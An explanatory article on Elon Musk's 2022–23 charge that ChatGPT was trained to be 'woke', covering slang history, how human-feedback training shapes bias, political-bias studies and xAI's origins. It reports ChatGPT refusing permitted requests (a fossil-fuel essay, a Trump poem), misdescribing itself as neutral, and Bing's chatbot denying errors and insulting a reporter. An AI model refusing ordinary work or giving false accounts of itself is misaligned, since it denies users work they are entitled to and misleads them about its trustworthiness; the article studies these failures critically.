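# Elon Musk's call for a "based AI" and his charge that ChatGPT was trained to be woke, 2022–23

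## The words and the quarrel before December 2022

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, bought Twitter in October 2022. On 16 December he warned there that training AI to be "woke", which for him meant training it to lie, was "deadly". He was referring to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released on 30 November. Musk had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left in 2018. By the following spring he had posted the word "BasedAI" and set up a competitor, xAI. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing how the slang words "woke" and "based" changed meaning within about a decade. It also depends on the technical question of how political content gets into a chatbot's answers.

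### "Based"

Wordsworth (2025), in *What is 'based' based on?*, traces the slang word "based" to freebase, a form of cocaine prepared for inhaling that became popular in California in the 1970s and whose addicts were called baseheads. During the crack epidemic of the 1980s, according to Dictionary.com's slang entry for *based*, the word could be used on the West Coast as an insult for people who were addicted to crack, behaved as if they were, or were eccentric.

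One of them was the Californian rapper Brandon McCartney, who performs as Lil B and decided to reclaim the word. His group The Pack called its first album *Based Boys* (2007), and in a 2010 interview with the magazine Complex he defined "based" as "being yourself. Not being scared of what people think about you." He added that it meant being positive. He took the name BasedGod, and for his fans the word stood for him and his outlook, with no link to a political party.

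"Based" acquired a political use in 2014 through Gamergate, an online campaign against women who criticised sexism in video games, though its supporters said it was about ethics in games journalism. Christina Hoff Sommers, a conservative commentator and critic of feminism, published a video defending games against the charge of sexism, and grateful Gamergate supporters named her "Based Mom". The Fader's *Right-wing idiots have been using Lil B's name in vain* (2017), a hostile essay by a Lil B fan, argues that this use resembles Lil B's because both take something others condemn and call it good. By 2016 Donald Trump's supporters on the discussion site Reddit were calling public figures they approved of "based". In March 2017 a man named Kyle Chapman hit an anti-fascist protester over the head with a wooden rod at a pro-Trump rally in Berkeley. Admirers on the message board 4chan cheered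 him on, and he became known as "Based Stick Man".

In *Based and confused*, Hagen and de Zeeuw (2023) tracked the word "based" across Twitter, Reddit and 4chan from 2010 to 2021 and found that its far-right sense partly survived but grew diffuse as other communities took the word up. They argue that "based" has a reusable core meaning, not caring what others think and being true to oneself, to which each community attaches its own politics. The word can therefore signal either candour or allegiance, because it praises someone for defying disapproval without specifying whose. Among people who feel that progressives police their speech, the disapproval is assumed to come from progressives, and the compliment signals allegiance. Elsewhere, a grandmother can be called based for being rude about a politician. The entry for *based* in Green's Dictionary of Slang also warns that ironic use is just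 as common and that the intended meaning can be hard to make out.

Some people now believe that "based" is short for "based in fact", an etymology that Wordsworth found in a New York Times guest column and rejects. The error matters here because Musk later presented the AI he wanted as a truthful one, and nothing in the word's history concerns accuracy. A person can say exactly what he thinks, despite general disapproval, and be wrong. The newspaper itself later defined the word neutrally, as slang for a bold move or for someone who disregards how others feel. Complex's *The 'New York Times' Criticized for Not Giving Lil B Props* reports that fans were annoyed that the rapper's name was left out.

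An FBI definition of "based" became public in early April 2023, about five weeks after Musk's "BasedAI" post. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, had obtained FBI reference documents on domestic extremism that included glossaries. In the glossary for racially or ethnically motivated violent extremism, "based" can refer to "someone who has been converted to racist ideology" or indicate ideological agreement. "Redpilled", often paired with it in the phrase "based and redpilled", has its own entry. The term comes from the film *The Matrix*, in which a red pill wakes the hero to reality. The FBI defines the extremist sense, as quoted by Fox News, as the adoption of racist, anti-Semitic or fascist beliefs.

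*Here’s FBI Glossary for Flagging ‘Violent Extremism’* (Lucas, 2023), published by the Heritage Foundation's own news outlet, reported that Heritage's investigators had accused the bureau of equating protected speech with violence. American conservatives were not the only critics. *Based and redpilled* (Waite, 2023), in the British youth magazine Dazed, argued that treating such words as signs of extremism was an overreach when so much of online culture is ironic, and spiked's *No, being ‘red-pilled’ doesn’t make you a terrorist* (2023) called the briefing bizarre.

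The FBI had qualified its glossary more than the headlines suggested. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Cringe* (2023), the glossary also gave the everyday sense of "based", a word for agreeing with something, and the bureau said that using the terms would not by itself warrant an investigation. NTD's *FBI Includes 'Based' and 'Redpilled' in Its Glossary of Extremist Terms* (2023) quotes a similar caveat, that no single indicator should suffice, but this one comes from the companion guide on "incels", men who define themselves by their lack of sexual partners. So the critics had a good case about the word's usual meaning, but a weaker one about what would happen to people who used it.

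### "Woke" and the "woke mind virus"

"Woke" changed from a term of praise to an insult. In African-American English, "stay woke" was advice to keep alert to racial danger. The singer Lead Belly used it that way on a 1938 recording about the Scottsboro Boys, nine black teenagers and young men whom Alabama had prosecuted on a false charge of rape. Black Lives Matter activists made the phrase famous in 2014, and by the end of the decade people were using it as a general insult for anyone who seemed to lean left, according to UMass Amherst's *When did 'Woke' Become a Four-Letter Word?* Literary Hub's *When (and Why) Exactly Did Elon Musk Make His Hard Turn* dates the word's negative turn later, after the George Floyd protests of 2020. By 2021 national Republicans were routinely attacking "wokeness".

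The fact-checking site Snopes cites two Merriam-Webster definitions of "woke". One describes a person who pays attention to racial and social justice. The other, which is hostile, describes a person who is liberal on those matters in a way that people consider unreasonable or extreme. The hostile definition depends on a judgment, which makes it hard to test whether a chatbot is woke, because two readers can agree on what an answer says and still disagree about whether it is unreasonable.

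Musk did not coin "woke mind virus". Know Your Meme's *Woke Mind Virus* traces the phrase online to 2018 and 2019. He called the coronavirus panic a "mind virus" in the spring of 2020, and his first known public use of the longer phrase was a post in December 2021 that read "traceroute woke_mind_virus". Traceroute is a tool that maps the path data takes across a network, so the joke was a search for the source of an infection. Know Your Meme dates the post to 19 December, while The Independent places it a week before Christmas, the 18th. He posted in the evening, so time zones may explain the difference.

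Two days later, on 21 December, the satirical website The Babylon Bee published an interview in which its chief executive, Seth Dillon, asked Musk why he thought wokeness was so destructive. Musk answered that it gave people "a shield to be mean and cruel, armored in false virtue". Snopes' *Did Elon Musk Say ‘Wokeness Gives People a Shield to be Mean’* confirms that he said this.

Musk's claims about the virus grew through 2022. In April he blamed it for the financial troubles of the streaming company Netflix. On 18 May he called Yale University the epicentre of a virus "attempting to destroy civilization", and the next day he added that humanity would never reach Mars unless someone stopped it. On 25 November, by then the owner of Twitter, he wrote that the virus had penetrated entertainment and was pushing civilisation towards suicide, and said in a follow-up that this was not hyperbole.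 In December he posted that either the virus would be defeated "or nothing else matters". Snopes, which collected these posts, treats them as statements of opinion. In the posts it quotes, Musk does not explain how a streaming service's programming or a university's politics would bring down a civilisation.

Accounts differ on why Musk came to think this way. The Los Angeles Times' *The biggest ideas and pettiest rages in Walter Isaacson’s Elon Musk biography* reports Isaacson's account that a daughter's gender transition and her break with her father, around 2020, made his turmoil political; Musk blamed her progressive school. Slobodian and Tarnoff (2026), in the critical essay *Elon Musk vs the woke mind virus*, think family grievance is too small an explanation. In their reading, he saw Twitter as a network that spread the "woke mind virus" and bought it to take control. Shortly after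 the purchase, he found old "#StayWoke" T-shirts in a closet at headquarters and posted a video of them, then a picture of new merchandise reading "#Stay@Work".

Musk gave his clearest account of the phrase "woke mind virus" later, in a television interview with the comedian Bill Maher. He named two dangerous aspects, hostility to merit and the suppression of free speech. TheBlaze's *Elon Musk blasts 'woke mind virus' in revealing interview with Bill Maher* quotes him as saying of the second that "you can't question things". Applied to a chatbot, that complaint fits a refusal to do what the user asked better than it fits a lie.

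### Musk and OpenAI

Musk worried about AI before he worried about wokeness. According to Isaacson, he argued with Google co-founder Larry Page at a party in 2013 about the danger AI posed to humanity. Page dismissed his attachment to human consciousness as sentimental and "specist", and Musk replied that he was pro-human. Musk resolved that Page should not control the future of AI, and in 2015 he co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman as a non-profit that would share its work openly.

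Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, citing a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's own AI work (Mollman, 2022, *Elon Musk's history with OpenAI*). Slobodian and Tarnoff give another, compatible reason, that he had wanted more control over the organisation's direction. In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, in which investors' returns are limited, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Musk, by then an outside critic, posted in 2020 that he had no control over OpenAI and very little insight into it, and that his confidence in its safety was "not high".

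ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, and Musk first reacted with admiration and alarm. "ChatGPT is scary good," he wrote on 3 December. "We are not far from dangerously strong AI." That month he also announced that he had just learned OpenAI had access to Twitter's database for training, and that he had paused it pending answers about governance and revenue. He complained that OpenAI had started as open-source and non-profit and was no longer either. Mollman's article of 11 December quotes Musk on danger, data and corporate structure, but not on the politics of ChatGPT's answers. Musk complained about those politics five days later, when he was already quarrelling with OpenAI.

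### How OpenAI made ChatGPT

A chatbot like ChatGPT is trained in several stages, and each stage can introduce a political lean, meaning a measurable tendency of the chatbot's answers towards one side.

In the first stage, pretraining, engineers train a neural network to predict the next fragment of a word in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment of the network's internal numbers. After a vast number of adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly and has absorbed facts, errors and attitudes from what it was trained on. The choice of text can introduce a political lean. If the collection holds more writing from one political milieu than another, or if engineers filter for "quality" in a way that favours certain publications, the likeliest continuation of a sentence about immigration shifts, even if nobody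 intended it. The model does not yet systematically refuse requests at this stage, because it only continues text and may follow a question with more questions.

Slobodian and Tarnoff call language models "statistical mirrors of their inputs" and conclude that they cannot be truth-seeking devices. The image is a fair description of pretraining, but it understates what later training does.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of examples. For ChatGPT, people wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate the assistant's part. At this stage, people decide what a good answer looks like. If the writers decline to joke about one group but joke about another, the model can learn the difference. The examples also include polite refusals, which the model learns to imitate.

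In human-feedback training, the model produces several answers to the same request, and raters rank them using the company's guidelines. Engineers then use the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices. Engineers usually model the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a one-point lead means about 73 per cent. Finally, the chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot towards high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

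That last step can magnify a small preference. Suppose, as an invented example, that six raters in ten prefer a cautious answer to a blunt one, which the rule above turns into a lead of about 0.4 points. Suppose also that the chatbot at first gave the two answers equally often, and that the penalty has a weight of 0.1. If training ran all the way to its optimum, the odds of the cautious answer would be e^(0.4/0.1), or about 58 to 1 using the unrounded lead, so the chatbot would give it about 98 times in 100. Real training stops short of the optimum and the weights vary, but the effect runs in the same direction. A mildly one-sided group of raters could therefore produce a markedly one-sided chatbot without anyone instructing them to, and guidelines that favoured one side would do so faster.

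Refusals can spread in the same way. When raters reward the model for refusing to help with a bomb, it may also learn to refuse harmless requests that sound risky. No stage so far checks answers against the facts. Raters mark down only the falsehoods they notice, so a confident error that they find agreeable can earn a high score. To that extent, Musk's fear that training could teach a model to say false things has a basis, though the falsehoods could favor any political side and could arise without any intent to deceive.

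The moderation filter is a separate program that reads the user's request or the chatbot's answer and estimates how likely the text is to fall into categories such as hate, threats, sexual material or self-harm. If the estimate is above some threshold, the service shows a warning or blocks the text. The filter's training data can lead it to score an insult to one group as hateful and the same insult to another as harmless. But it cannot make the chatbot say something false, since it only flags or blocks text. In December 2022, a user who got a refusal in the chatbot's own words could not tell whether it came from a trainer's example, from the raters' rankings or from training on something else that the chatbot had applied too broadly.

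## The posts about ChatGPT and OpenAI's reply, December 2022 to mid-February 2023

Others had treated ChatGPT's caution as political before Musk did. In early December 2022 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen predicted that a fight over AI censorship, which he named "World War Orwell", would dwarf the one over social media. *What are the politics of ChatGPT?* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agreed that the fight was coming but took a milder view of the chatbot. The post said that ChatGPT seemed to minimise controversy, partly for commercial reasons, and that any bias might come from its training data rather than its makers.

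### The posts in order

On 16 December Musk wrote: "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly." Reports differ on whose post he was answering. *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the ‘woke’ A.I. company* (Prakash, 2023) says he was replying to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A later article, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’* (Prakash, 2023), describes Altman's post as a complaint about users who coaxed racist and sexist answers out of the company's tools and then took offence at them. Vice's *‘Just Another Hype Cycle’* says Musk was replying to a user who had asked Altman to "turn off the woke settings for GPT". Both accounts could be right if the user was replying to Altman and Musk replied further down the thread, but neither outlet reproduces the thread to confirm this. Neither account mentions a false answer by ChatGPT.

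A week later Alex Epstein, author of *The Moral Case for Fossil Fuels*, posted a screenshot of ChatGPT refusing his request for a ten-paragraph argument for using more fossil fuels to increase human happiness. The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, reported that ChatGPT responded that promoting fossil fuels went against its programming, and cited the harm they do to the climate and to health. Epstein asked Altman the reason for the policy and pointed out that ChatGPT used to write such arguments. Musk commented, "There is great danger in training an AI to lie." Altman told Epstein that the refusal was "unintended". The blog Chicago Boyz dates Epstein's post to 23 December, while The Post Millennial gives a Saturday, presumably the 24th.

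Other attempts make it doubtful that OpenAI had a settled policy on the subject. The Chicago Boyz blogger typed in Epstein's exact request a couple of days later and got a decent essay in favour of fossil fuels. In a follow-up, *ChatGPT and Fossil Fuels*, the blogger reported that the same request was again refused. The blogger then asked what the best argument would be if someone else made it, and ChatGPT listed ten points, including affordability, reliability and energy independence. The blogger took the phrase about "programming" as a sign that people had deliberately made the change. That is weak evidence, because ChatGPT generates such phrases the same way as the rest of its text and has no reliable access to the reasons for its behaviour.

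On 1 February 2023 a Twitter post about ChatGPT drew 29 million views. ChatGPT had declined to write a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes but had written one about Joe Biden's. Musk replied to the post, "It is a serious concern." USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) quotes the refusal, in which ChatGPT said it did not produce content that was "partisan, biased or political in nature", and a line from the other poem calling Biden "a leader with a heart so true". Users found similar contrasts. The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields* (2023) mentions that ChatGPT refused to write a song praising the Republican senator Ted Cruz but wrote one praising Fidel Castro.

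OpenAI's staff could not explain the Trump refusal, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump* (2023). They told the reporter that the company had never made a rule or trained the model to avoid him. The reporter guessed that raters had marked down incendiary answers, and that the model had learned to associate Trump's name with incendiary text because so much online writing about him is abusive. The guess fits the way human-feedback training can spread refusals beyond their target, but it relies on the word of employees who had a reason to deny intent. Alexander Zubatov, a conservative commentator who had been collecting examples, told Semafor that the disclaimers looked "hard coded" and that someone had "their thumb on the scale".

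Aaron Sibarium, a reporter at the conservative Washington Free Beacon, posted the most famous example on 5 February. He had asked ChatGPT whether it would be morally acceptable to say a racial slur if that were the only way to stop an atomic bomb. It answered that doing so is never morally acceptable, even then, and recommended looking for alternatives. Villarreal's *Elon Musk finds it 'concerning'* (2023), which is hostile to Musk, gives the exchange and dates Musk's one-word reply, "Concerning", to 6 February.

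None of these posts contains the phrase "woke mind virus". The Daily Beast presents it as Musk's own term for what he wanted to free AI from, but quotes no post in which he applied it to ChatGPT. He had used it for Netflix, Yale and civilisation in general, so a reporter could easily have extended it to AI, or Musk may have done so himself in conversation.

### From "woke" to "lie"

Musk did not set his posts out as an argument, but they assume one with three premises:

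1. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to follow a progressive political line.
2. Following that line means saying things that ChatGPT does not "think" are true.
3. A powerful AI trained to do that is dangerous.

Musk's wording about what an AI thinks comes from July 2023, when he introduced xAI in a live audio session on Twitter. He said that training an AI to be politically correct amounts to training it not to say what it actually thinks is true. This is clearer than the December post because it explains why he equates "woke" with "lie". It also makes the charge harder to prove, since he would have to show both that the chatbot gave a false answer and that it holds another view that its training keeps it from stating.

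Musk has since used HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to explain the danger. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them know about it. In Musk's telling, HAL resolves the conflict by deciding to deliver them dead, and the lesson is that nobody should force an AI to lie.

The worry is reasonable, although a film is not evidence about real systems. An AI that learns to mislead people for an approved purpose may go on to mislead them for other purposes, and its operators can then no longer rely on what it reports. The same worry would apply to a chatbot trained to flatter its owner or a government, not only to one trained to deceive for progressive ends. HAL's danger also depends on the astronauts not knowing that it is keeping something from them, whereas Epstein knew at once that ChatGPT had refused him.

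His example is a refusal, which is not in itself a claim about fossil fuels. The reasons ChatGPT gave him, that fossil fuels contribute to climate change and can damage health, were true. The false statement was in the older answer, which he had posted to show what ChatGPT used to do. ChatGPT wrote there, as quoted by The Post Millennial, that there was "a lack of concrete evidence" that human activity was the main cause of climate change. The refusal Musk objected to was therefore more accurate than the answer it replaced, though it was still a fault in a writing tool, because someone who asks for a one-sided case should get one.

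ChatGPT also withheld something when users asked for poems. A poem praising a politician is hardly a statement of fact, so neither writing one nor declining to write one is a lie. But ChatGPT told one user that it did not produce partisan content and then produced some in favor of Biden, so its description of itself was false. Whether it was a lie depends on whether anything in the model represented the description as false, which a screenshot of its answers cannot show.

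ChatGPT's answer to Sibarium was a value judgement, not a refusal or a factual claim. It was a bad judgement, since hardly anyone would let millions die to avoid saying a slur that nobody need hear. This example fits the first premise best, because a sensible rule against slurs seems to have become absolute. It does not show that ChatGPT held a different view and hid it. Musk did have grounds for concern, but they have little to do with honesty. A system that sincerely ranked good manners above human lives would be dangerous if anyone put it in charge of something important.

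### The objections

Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Is Bringing the Culture Wars to AI*, argued that Musk had conflated two problems. Language models often state falsehoods confidently, and Perrigo describes AI companies' efforts to stop their models from producing racist and sexist text as largely separate work. On this view, loosening the limits on offensive text would not make a chatbot more truthful.

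The best reply on Musk's behalf is that the two kinds of work overlap in the ratings. OpenAI's raters gave each answer a single overall preference that combined accuracy, tone and inoffensiveness. A rater could mark down a true statement because it sounded offensive, and training would then make such statements rarer. To show that this had happened, a critic would need a factual question that ChatGPT got wrong because progressives would dislike the correct answer. Musk's examples do not include one, so Perrigo's objection holds against the posts as written, though it does not rule out the effect.

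Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice that "woke" is so subjective that asking which chatbot is more woke is moot, and that the label treats a system that parrots its training data as a person. Tanya Goodin, an AI ethicist, told The Daily Beast that the word suggests sentience and could lead the public to distrust even simple facts from a chatbot. They are right about the word, and their objection to treating a chatbot as a person counts even more against "lie" than against "woke". But the complaint about politics doesn't depend on the word. An essay in The American Mind (2023) dropped "woke" as too subjective but kept the critics' shared claim that ChatGPT's answers skewed to the left. That claim can be true even if the model has no opinions.

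Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, accepted that the training data was biased but said the bias was toward the present, not toward a political party. Far more digital text records today's views on the roles of men and women than those of the 1950s, so a model reflects today's views. This may account for some of ChatGPT's answers, but it does not explain why ChatGPT wrote a poem for one living president and refused to write one for another.

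Some outputs also didn't fit a consistent progressive line. Vice cites an answer in which ChatGPT said that people from North Korea, Syria, Iran and Sudan should be tortured. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, gave perhaps the most balanced description in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*. He said that ChatGPT cannot care about politics, but that its training teaches it to sidestep charged topics and to be sensitive about marginalised groups. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation granted in the same article that no AI can be politically neutral, but said that OpenAI had "overcorrected". Both accept that training shaped the answers on these topics, but the size and direction of the effect still need to be measured.

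### What researchers measured

In *Danger in the Machine*, written for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2023) gave 15 political orientation tests to the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 9 January. He typed each question into the chat, entered the replies in the test's online form and recorded the result. Fourteen tests rated ChatGPT as left-leaning and one as moderate, and the results were similar when he repeated them. Its answers opposed the death penalty and favoured abortion rights, more immigration, a minimum wage and higher taxes on the wealthy. When Rozado asked directly about its political orientation, ChatGPT mostly replied that it had none.

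That denial is the best evidence from the period for Musk's word "lie", because it was false, it recurred, and it could mislead users about how far to trust ChatGPT's other answers. But it does not require a hidden belief, since a model trained to call itself neutral will do so whatever answers it gives on abortion.

Quizzes of this kind have limits. Whoever writes a quiz decides where the centre lies, and another writer might put it elsewhere. Most were written for people, whose views are expected to be fairly stable, whereas a chatbot's answer can change with the wording of the question. They often force a choice where ChatGPT might otherwise describe both sides, and few users talk to a chatbot by agreeing or disagreeing with a list of slogans. The results of the fifteen quizzes are not fifteen independent findings, since the quizzes cover much the same topics and Rozado gave them all to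 one model. Most important for Musk's charge, many items concern values, and it makes little sense to call a political position such as support for a minimum wage untrue.

Jochen Hartmann, Jasper Schwenzow and Maximilian Witte addressed some of these weaknesses in a paper also from January 2023. They gave ChatGPT 630 political statements from the political compass test and from two voting-advice tools that let German and Dutch citizens compare their views with those of real parties. ChatGPT's answers were closest to the Greens in both countries, and they called its orientation pro-environmental and left-libertarian. The result held when they negated the statements, so a habit of agreeing with everything cannot explain it. It also held when they changed the statements' order, formality and language. Matching answers to party programmes makes the findings less dependent on one quiz author's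 idea of the centre, though the model was still answering a questionnaire.

Rozado also tested OpenAI's moderation filter, the separate program that flags hateful text. He combined 356 adjectives for bad traits with 19 sentence templates to make up to 6,764 insults per group, changing only the group being insulted. The filter flagged negative comments about women more often than the same comments about men. It also flagged insults to liberals more often than insults to conservatives, and insults to Democrats more often than insults to Republicans. He got similar results with shorter and longer lists of adjectives.

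The design is stronger than a quiz because the paired sentences are identical apart from the target, and no one has to decide what a centrist would answer. Rozado reads the overall pattern as protection for groups that the left regards as disadvantaged, but he reports that the filter gave no special protection to the old, the poor or the less educated. The filter was clearly uneven, and the party results are hard to defend under any view of who is vulnerable. But it only flags or blocks text, so this is evidence of unequal treatment and not of lying.

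Together the two studies make a good case that ChatGPT leaned left in its first weeks, but they do not show that anybody intended it to. Rozado lists several possible sources: text from newspapers and universities whose staff lean left, the raters' own preferences, the instructions OpenAI gave them, and design decisions that may or may not have been deliberate. He also distinguishes questions that evidence can settle from those it cannot settle alone, a distinction that Musk's posts blur. He argues that an AI system may properly assert that vaccines do not cause autism, because the evidence supports it, but should not take sides on abortion or the death penalty.

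### OpenAI's reply of 16 February

Altman responded to the row over the poems on the day it broke, writing that OpenAI was working to make the default settings "more neutral" and that this was "harder than it sounds". OpenAI published its full answer, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), two weeks later. It does not name Musk. Bass (2023), in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone*, discussed it alongside the online right's complaints about "WokeGPT" and a run of plain errors by the new chatbots.

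OpenAI wrote that many of the complaints about biased or offensive answers were valid and had uncovered real limitations. It conceded that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests it should have met, met others it should have refused, and made things up. It acknowledged that models pick up biases from internet text and that the make-up of its reviewers, the people who rate answers, was another possible source. It promised to give reviewers clearer instructions on bias and on controversial figures, and said it was working on a way to publish aggregate demographic data about them.

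OpenAI denied that it intended any political bias. Its guidelines told reviewers not to favour any political group, and it described any biases that still emerged as "bugs, not features". If that is accurate, it answers Musk's charge about intent but does not change the political lean measured in ChatGPT's answers. The guidelines do not show how reviewers applied them, and OpenAI published only a portion of them. The company also said that it met its reviewers every week to answer questions and clarify its guidance. It could use those meetings to correct a slant, but its staff's own assumptions could also influence the ratings through them.

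The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reported that, in the published portion of the guidelines, OpenAI told reviewers the chatbot should generally comply when a user asks for an argument for some position, unless the idea is inflammatory or dangerous, as with genocide or slavery. Its example was "an argument for using more fossil fuels", which the chatbot was to provide "without qualifiers". So when ChatGPT told Epstein that such an argument went against its programming, it may have been misdescribing OpenAI's instructions. However, Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, notes that the guidelines are dated July 2022 but that OpenAI updated them in December, after the launch, so the fossil-fuel line could be a response to the complaint.

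The same document lists content "attempting to influence the political process" among the things ChatGPT should not produce. The rule is neutral as written, but reviewers might easily apply it more strictly to a poem about Trump than to one about Biden, and the model would learn to do the same. This would be a bug in OpenAI's sense, but users would still have seen ChatGPT treat the two men differently.

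OpenAI proposed letting users customise ChatGPT within limits, even if it then produced things the company strongly disagreed with. It warned that taking this too far could create "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people’s existing beliefs", a risk to truthfulness unrelated to wokeness. It also proposed outside audits and public input on ChatGPT's default behaviour. Its president, Greg Brockman, soon went further, saying the company had "made a mistake", as Benzinga's *Musk Criticizes ChatGPT For Being 'Woke'* reported. The day after OpenAI's post, the blogger Tim Boucher asked ChatGPT for the fossil-fuel argument. ChatGPT gave it, with a disclaimer before and a warning about pollution and climate change after.

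## From "BasedAI" to xAI, mid-February to July 2023

Andrew Torba, who runs the far-right social network Gab, called for a "based" AI before Musk did. In late January 2023 he urged his fellow Christians to join an "AI arms race" against tools such as ChatGPT. Thalen's *'Based AI'* quotes him as writing, "We need to start building a based AI." Torba wanted it to have no "hate speech" filters and to respect what he called "historical and Biblical Truth". In February Gab released an image generator named Gabby and promised an alternative to ChatGPT.

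Torba complained that every system Gab had tried was "skewed with a liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview". Koblentz-Stenzler (2024), in *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, connects this to a far-right belief called "Tay's Law", which holds that any sufficiently advanced AI becomes a white supremacist unless its makers prevent it. The name comes from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was denying the Holocaust within hours of its release in 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and 4chan users had deliberately fed it such material, so it is poor evidence for what an AI would say if left alone. Musk's posts mention neither Torba nor Tay, and "based" was common enough slang that he could have picked it up elsewhere. But he and Torba shared the idea that developers' safeguards hide what a chatbot would otherwise say.

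On 19 February, Musk posted one word, "BasedAI", in reply to the journalist Glenn Greenwald, who had written about the new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Greenwald said the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, sounded more "real and human" than ChatGPT, which he called a "sanctimonious, hectoring liberal scold". On 17 February, the Associated Press had described a conversation with the Bing chatbot. When the reporter challenged its accuracy, it complained about past news coverage, denied making any errors and eventually compared the reporter to Hitler and Pol Pot.

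Hetzner (2023), in *'Based AI'*, took the reply as praise for Bing, though he said it might be a joke, and thought Musk's bad relations with the news media, particularly the AP, probably explained it. If it was praise, Musk was applauding a chatbot that had just refused to admit a mistake. That fits the slang sense of "based", not caring what others think, much better than it fits an AI devoted to the truth. Greenwald's complaint that ChatGPT lectured people on politics when they had asked about something else was also more about manners than accuracy.

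On 28 February Musk posted "BasedAI" again, this time on its own, and followed it with a meme. In the meme, as Vice and Daniel (2023) describe it in *'Woke' vs. 'based'*, "Woke AI" and "Closed AI", drawn as Godzilla and King Kong, fight until "Based AI", a Shiba Inu dog with a baseball bat, scares both away.

### "Closed AI" and the texts with Altman

Musk's post of 17 February best explains "Closed AI". He wrote that he had named OpenAI as he did because it was meant to be open source, a non-profit counterweight to Google, but that it had become "a closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". Perrigo instead takes the phrase to refer to tech companies keeping the most racist and sexist versions of their chatbots from the public. That would make "Closed AI" mean almost the same as "Woke AI", so the sense suggested by Musk's post, written eleven days before the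 meme, is more natural. The meme is odd on that reading too, because it sets the two monsters against each other although Musk had made both complaints about one company.

Musk also pressed his complaint about OpenAI's structure in person. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, reports that Musk summoned Sam Altman to Twitter that February, told him to bring OpenAI's founding documents, and challenged him to justify turning a non-profit funded by donations into a business that could make millions. Altman insisted that the change was legitimate and that he held no shares himself. He offered Musk some, but Musk declined.

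On 18 February, the day after the "closed source" post, Altman texted Musk. The exchange became public in 2026 through pretrial documents in Musk's lawsuit against Altman (Roytburg, *Musk vs. Altman*, 2026). *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the texts. Altman called Musk his hero, admitted that OpenAI had got some things wrong, and said how much it hurt when Musk attacked the company in public. Musk apologised for any hurt but wrote that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Altman agreed about the stakes and asked what OpenAI should do differently, but said he did not see how attacks on Twitter helped civilisation. The published exchange ends without an answer from Musk.

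Musk was as alarmed in private as in public, which is some evidence that he meant it. But neither man mentioned wokeness in the texts, so it is unclear whether Musk thought civilisation was in danger from a slanted chatbot, Microsoft's influence or AI in general. Altman defended OpenAI as the reason that neither Google nor anyone else was on the way to "unilateral control over AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks). His warmth may have been partly tactical, since on 9 February he had asked in another message whether it would be a "good idea for me to tweet something nice about Elon".

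### What The Information reported

On 27 February The Information, a subscription technology news site, published *Fighting 'Woke AI,' Musk Recruits Team to Develop OpenAI Rival*. Jon Victor and Jessica Lessin reported that in recent weeks Musk had approached AI researchers about forming a new lab to develop an alternative to ChatGPT. Their sources were two people with direct knowledge of the effort and a third who had been briefed on the conversations.

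Musk was recruiting Igor Babuschkin, a specialist in the kind of model behind ChatGPT, to lead the work. Babuschkin had just left DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, and had also worked at OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023). He gave The Information an interview, but ThePrint's summary of the article reported that he had not officially signed on. He and Musk had discussed assembling a team but had no concrete plan to develop specific products.

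Victor and Lessin also suggested that the rival would have fewer restrictions on divisive subjects than ChatGPT or Bing's chatbot. They inferred this from Musk's public comments, which they said "imply" it, and did not attribute it to their three sources. In the same article, Babuschkin denied that fewer safeguards were Musk's objective. Vice quotes Babuschkin as saying that the aim was "to improve the reasoning abilities and the factualness of these language models", so that their answers would be more trustworthy and reliable.

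Babuschkin knew more about the project than anyone else who spoke on the record, but he had a reason to make it sound respectable, and Musk would set its aims. His goal was also separate from the one reporters inferred, since a chatbot can refuse fewer requests without becoming more accurate.

The headline and opening of The Information's story refer to "woke" AI but do not use the word "based", and neither do the passages that Vice and ThePrint took from further down. The word most likely came from Musk, who posted "BasedAI" the day after the story appeared. Vice combined the story and the post in a headline saying he was "Reportedly Building 'Based AI'". On 1 March Daniel wrote that The Information had reported a "based" start-up, and mistakenly derived the word from "based in fact". Two days later Perrigo called BasedAI the rumoured name of the venture. Vice and Perrigo quoted Babuschkin's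 denial, but readers who saw only the headlines would have learned of a chatbot with opposite politics that none of The Information's sources had described. Dazed (2023) still applied the label to the company in July.

The Information also became less precise in a follow-up article the next week, which stated that Musk had confirmed his plan for an "anti-woke" alternative. The responses from Musk that Vice lists are less definite: the post, the meme, and the reply "Absolutely" to a user who had shared the story and called ChatGPT biased.

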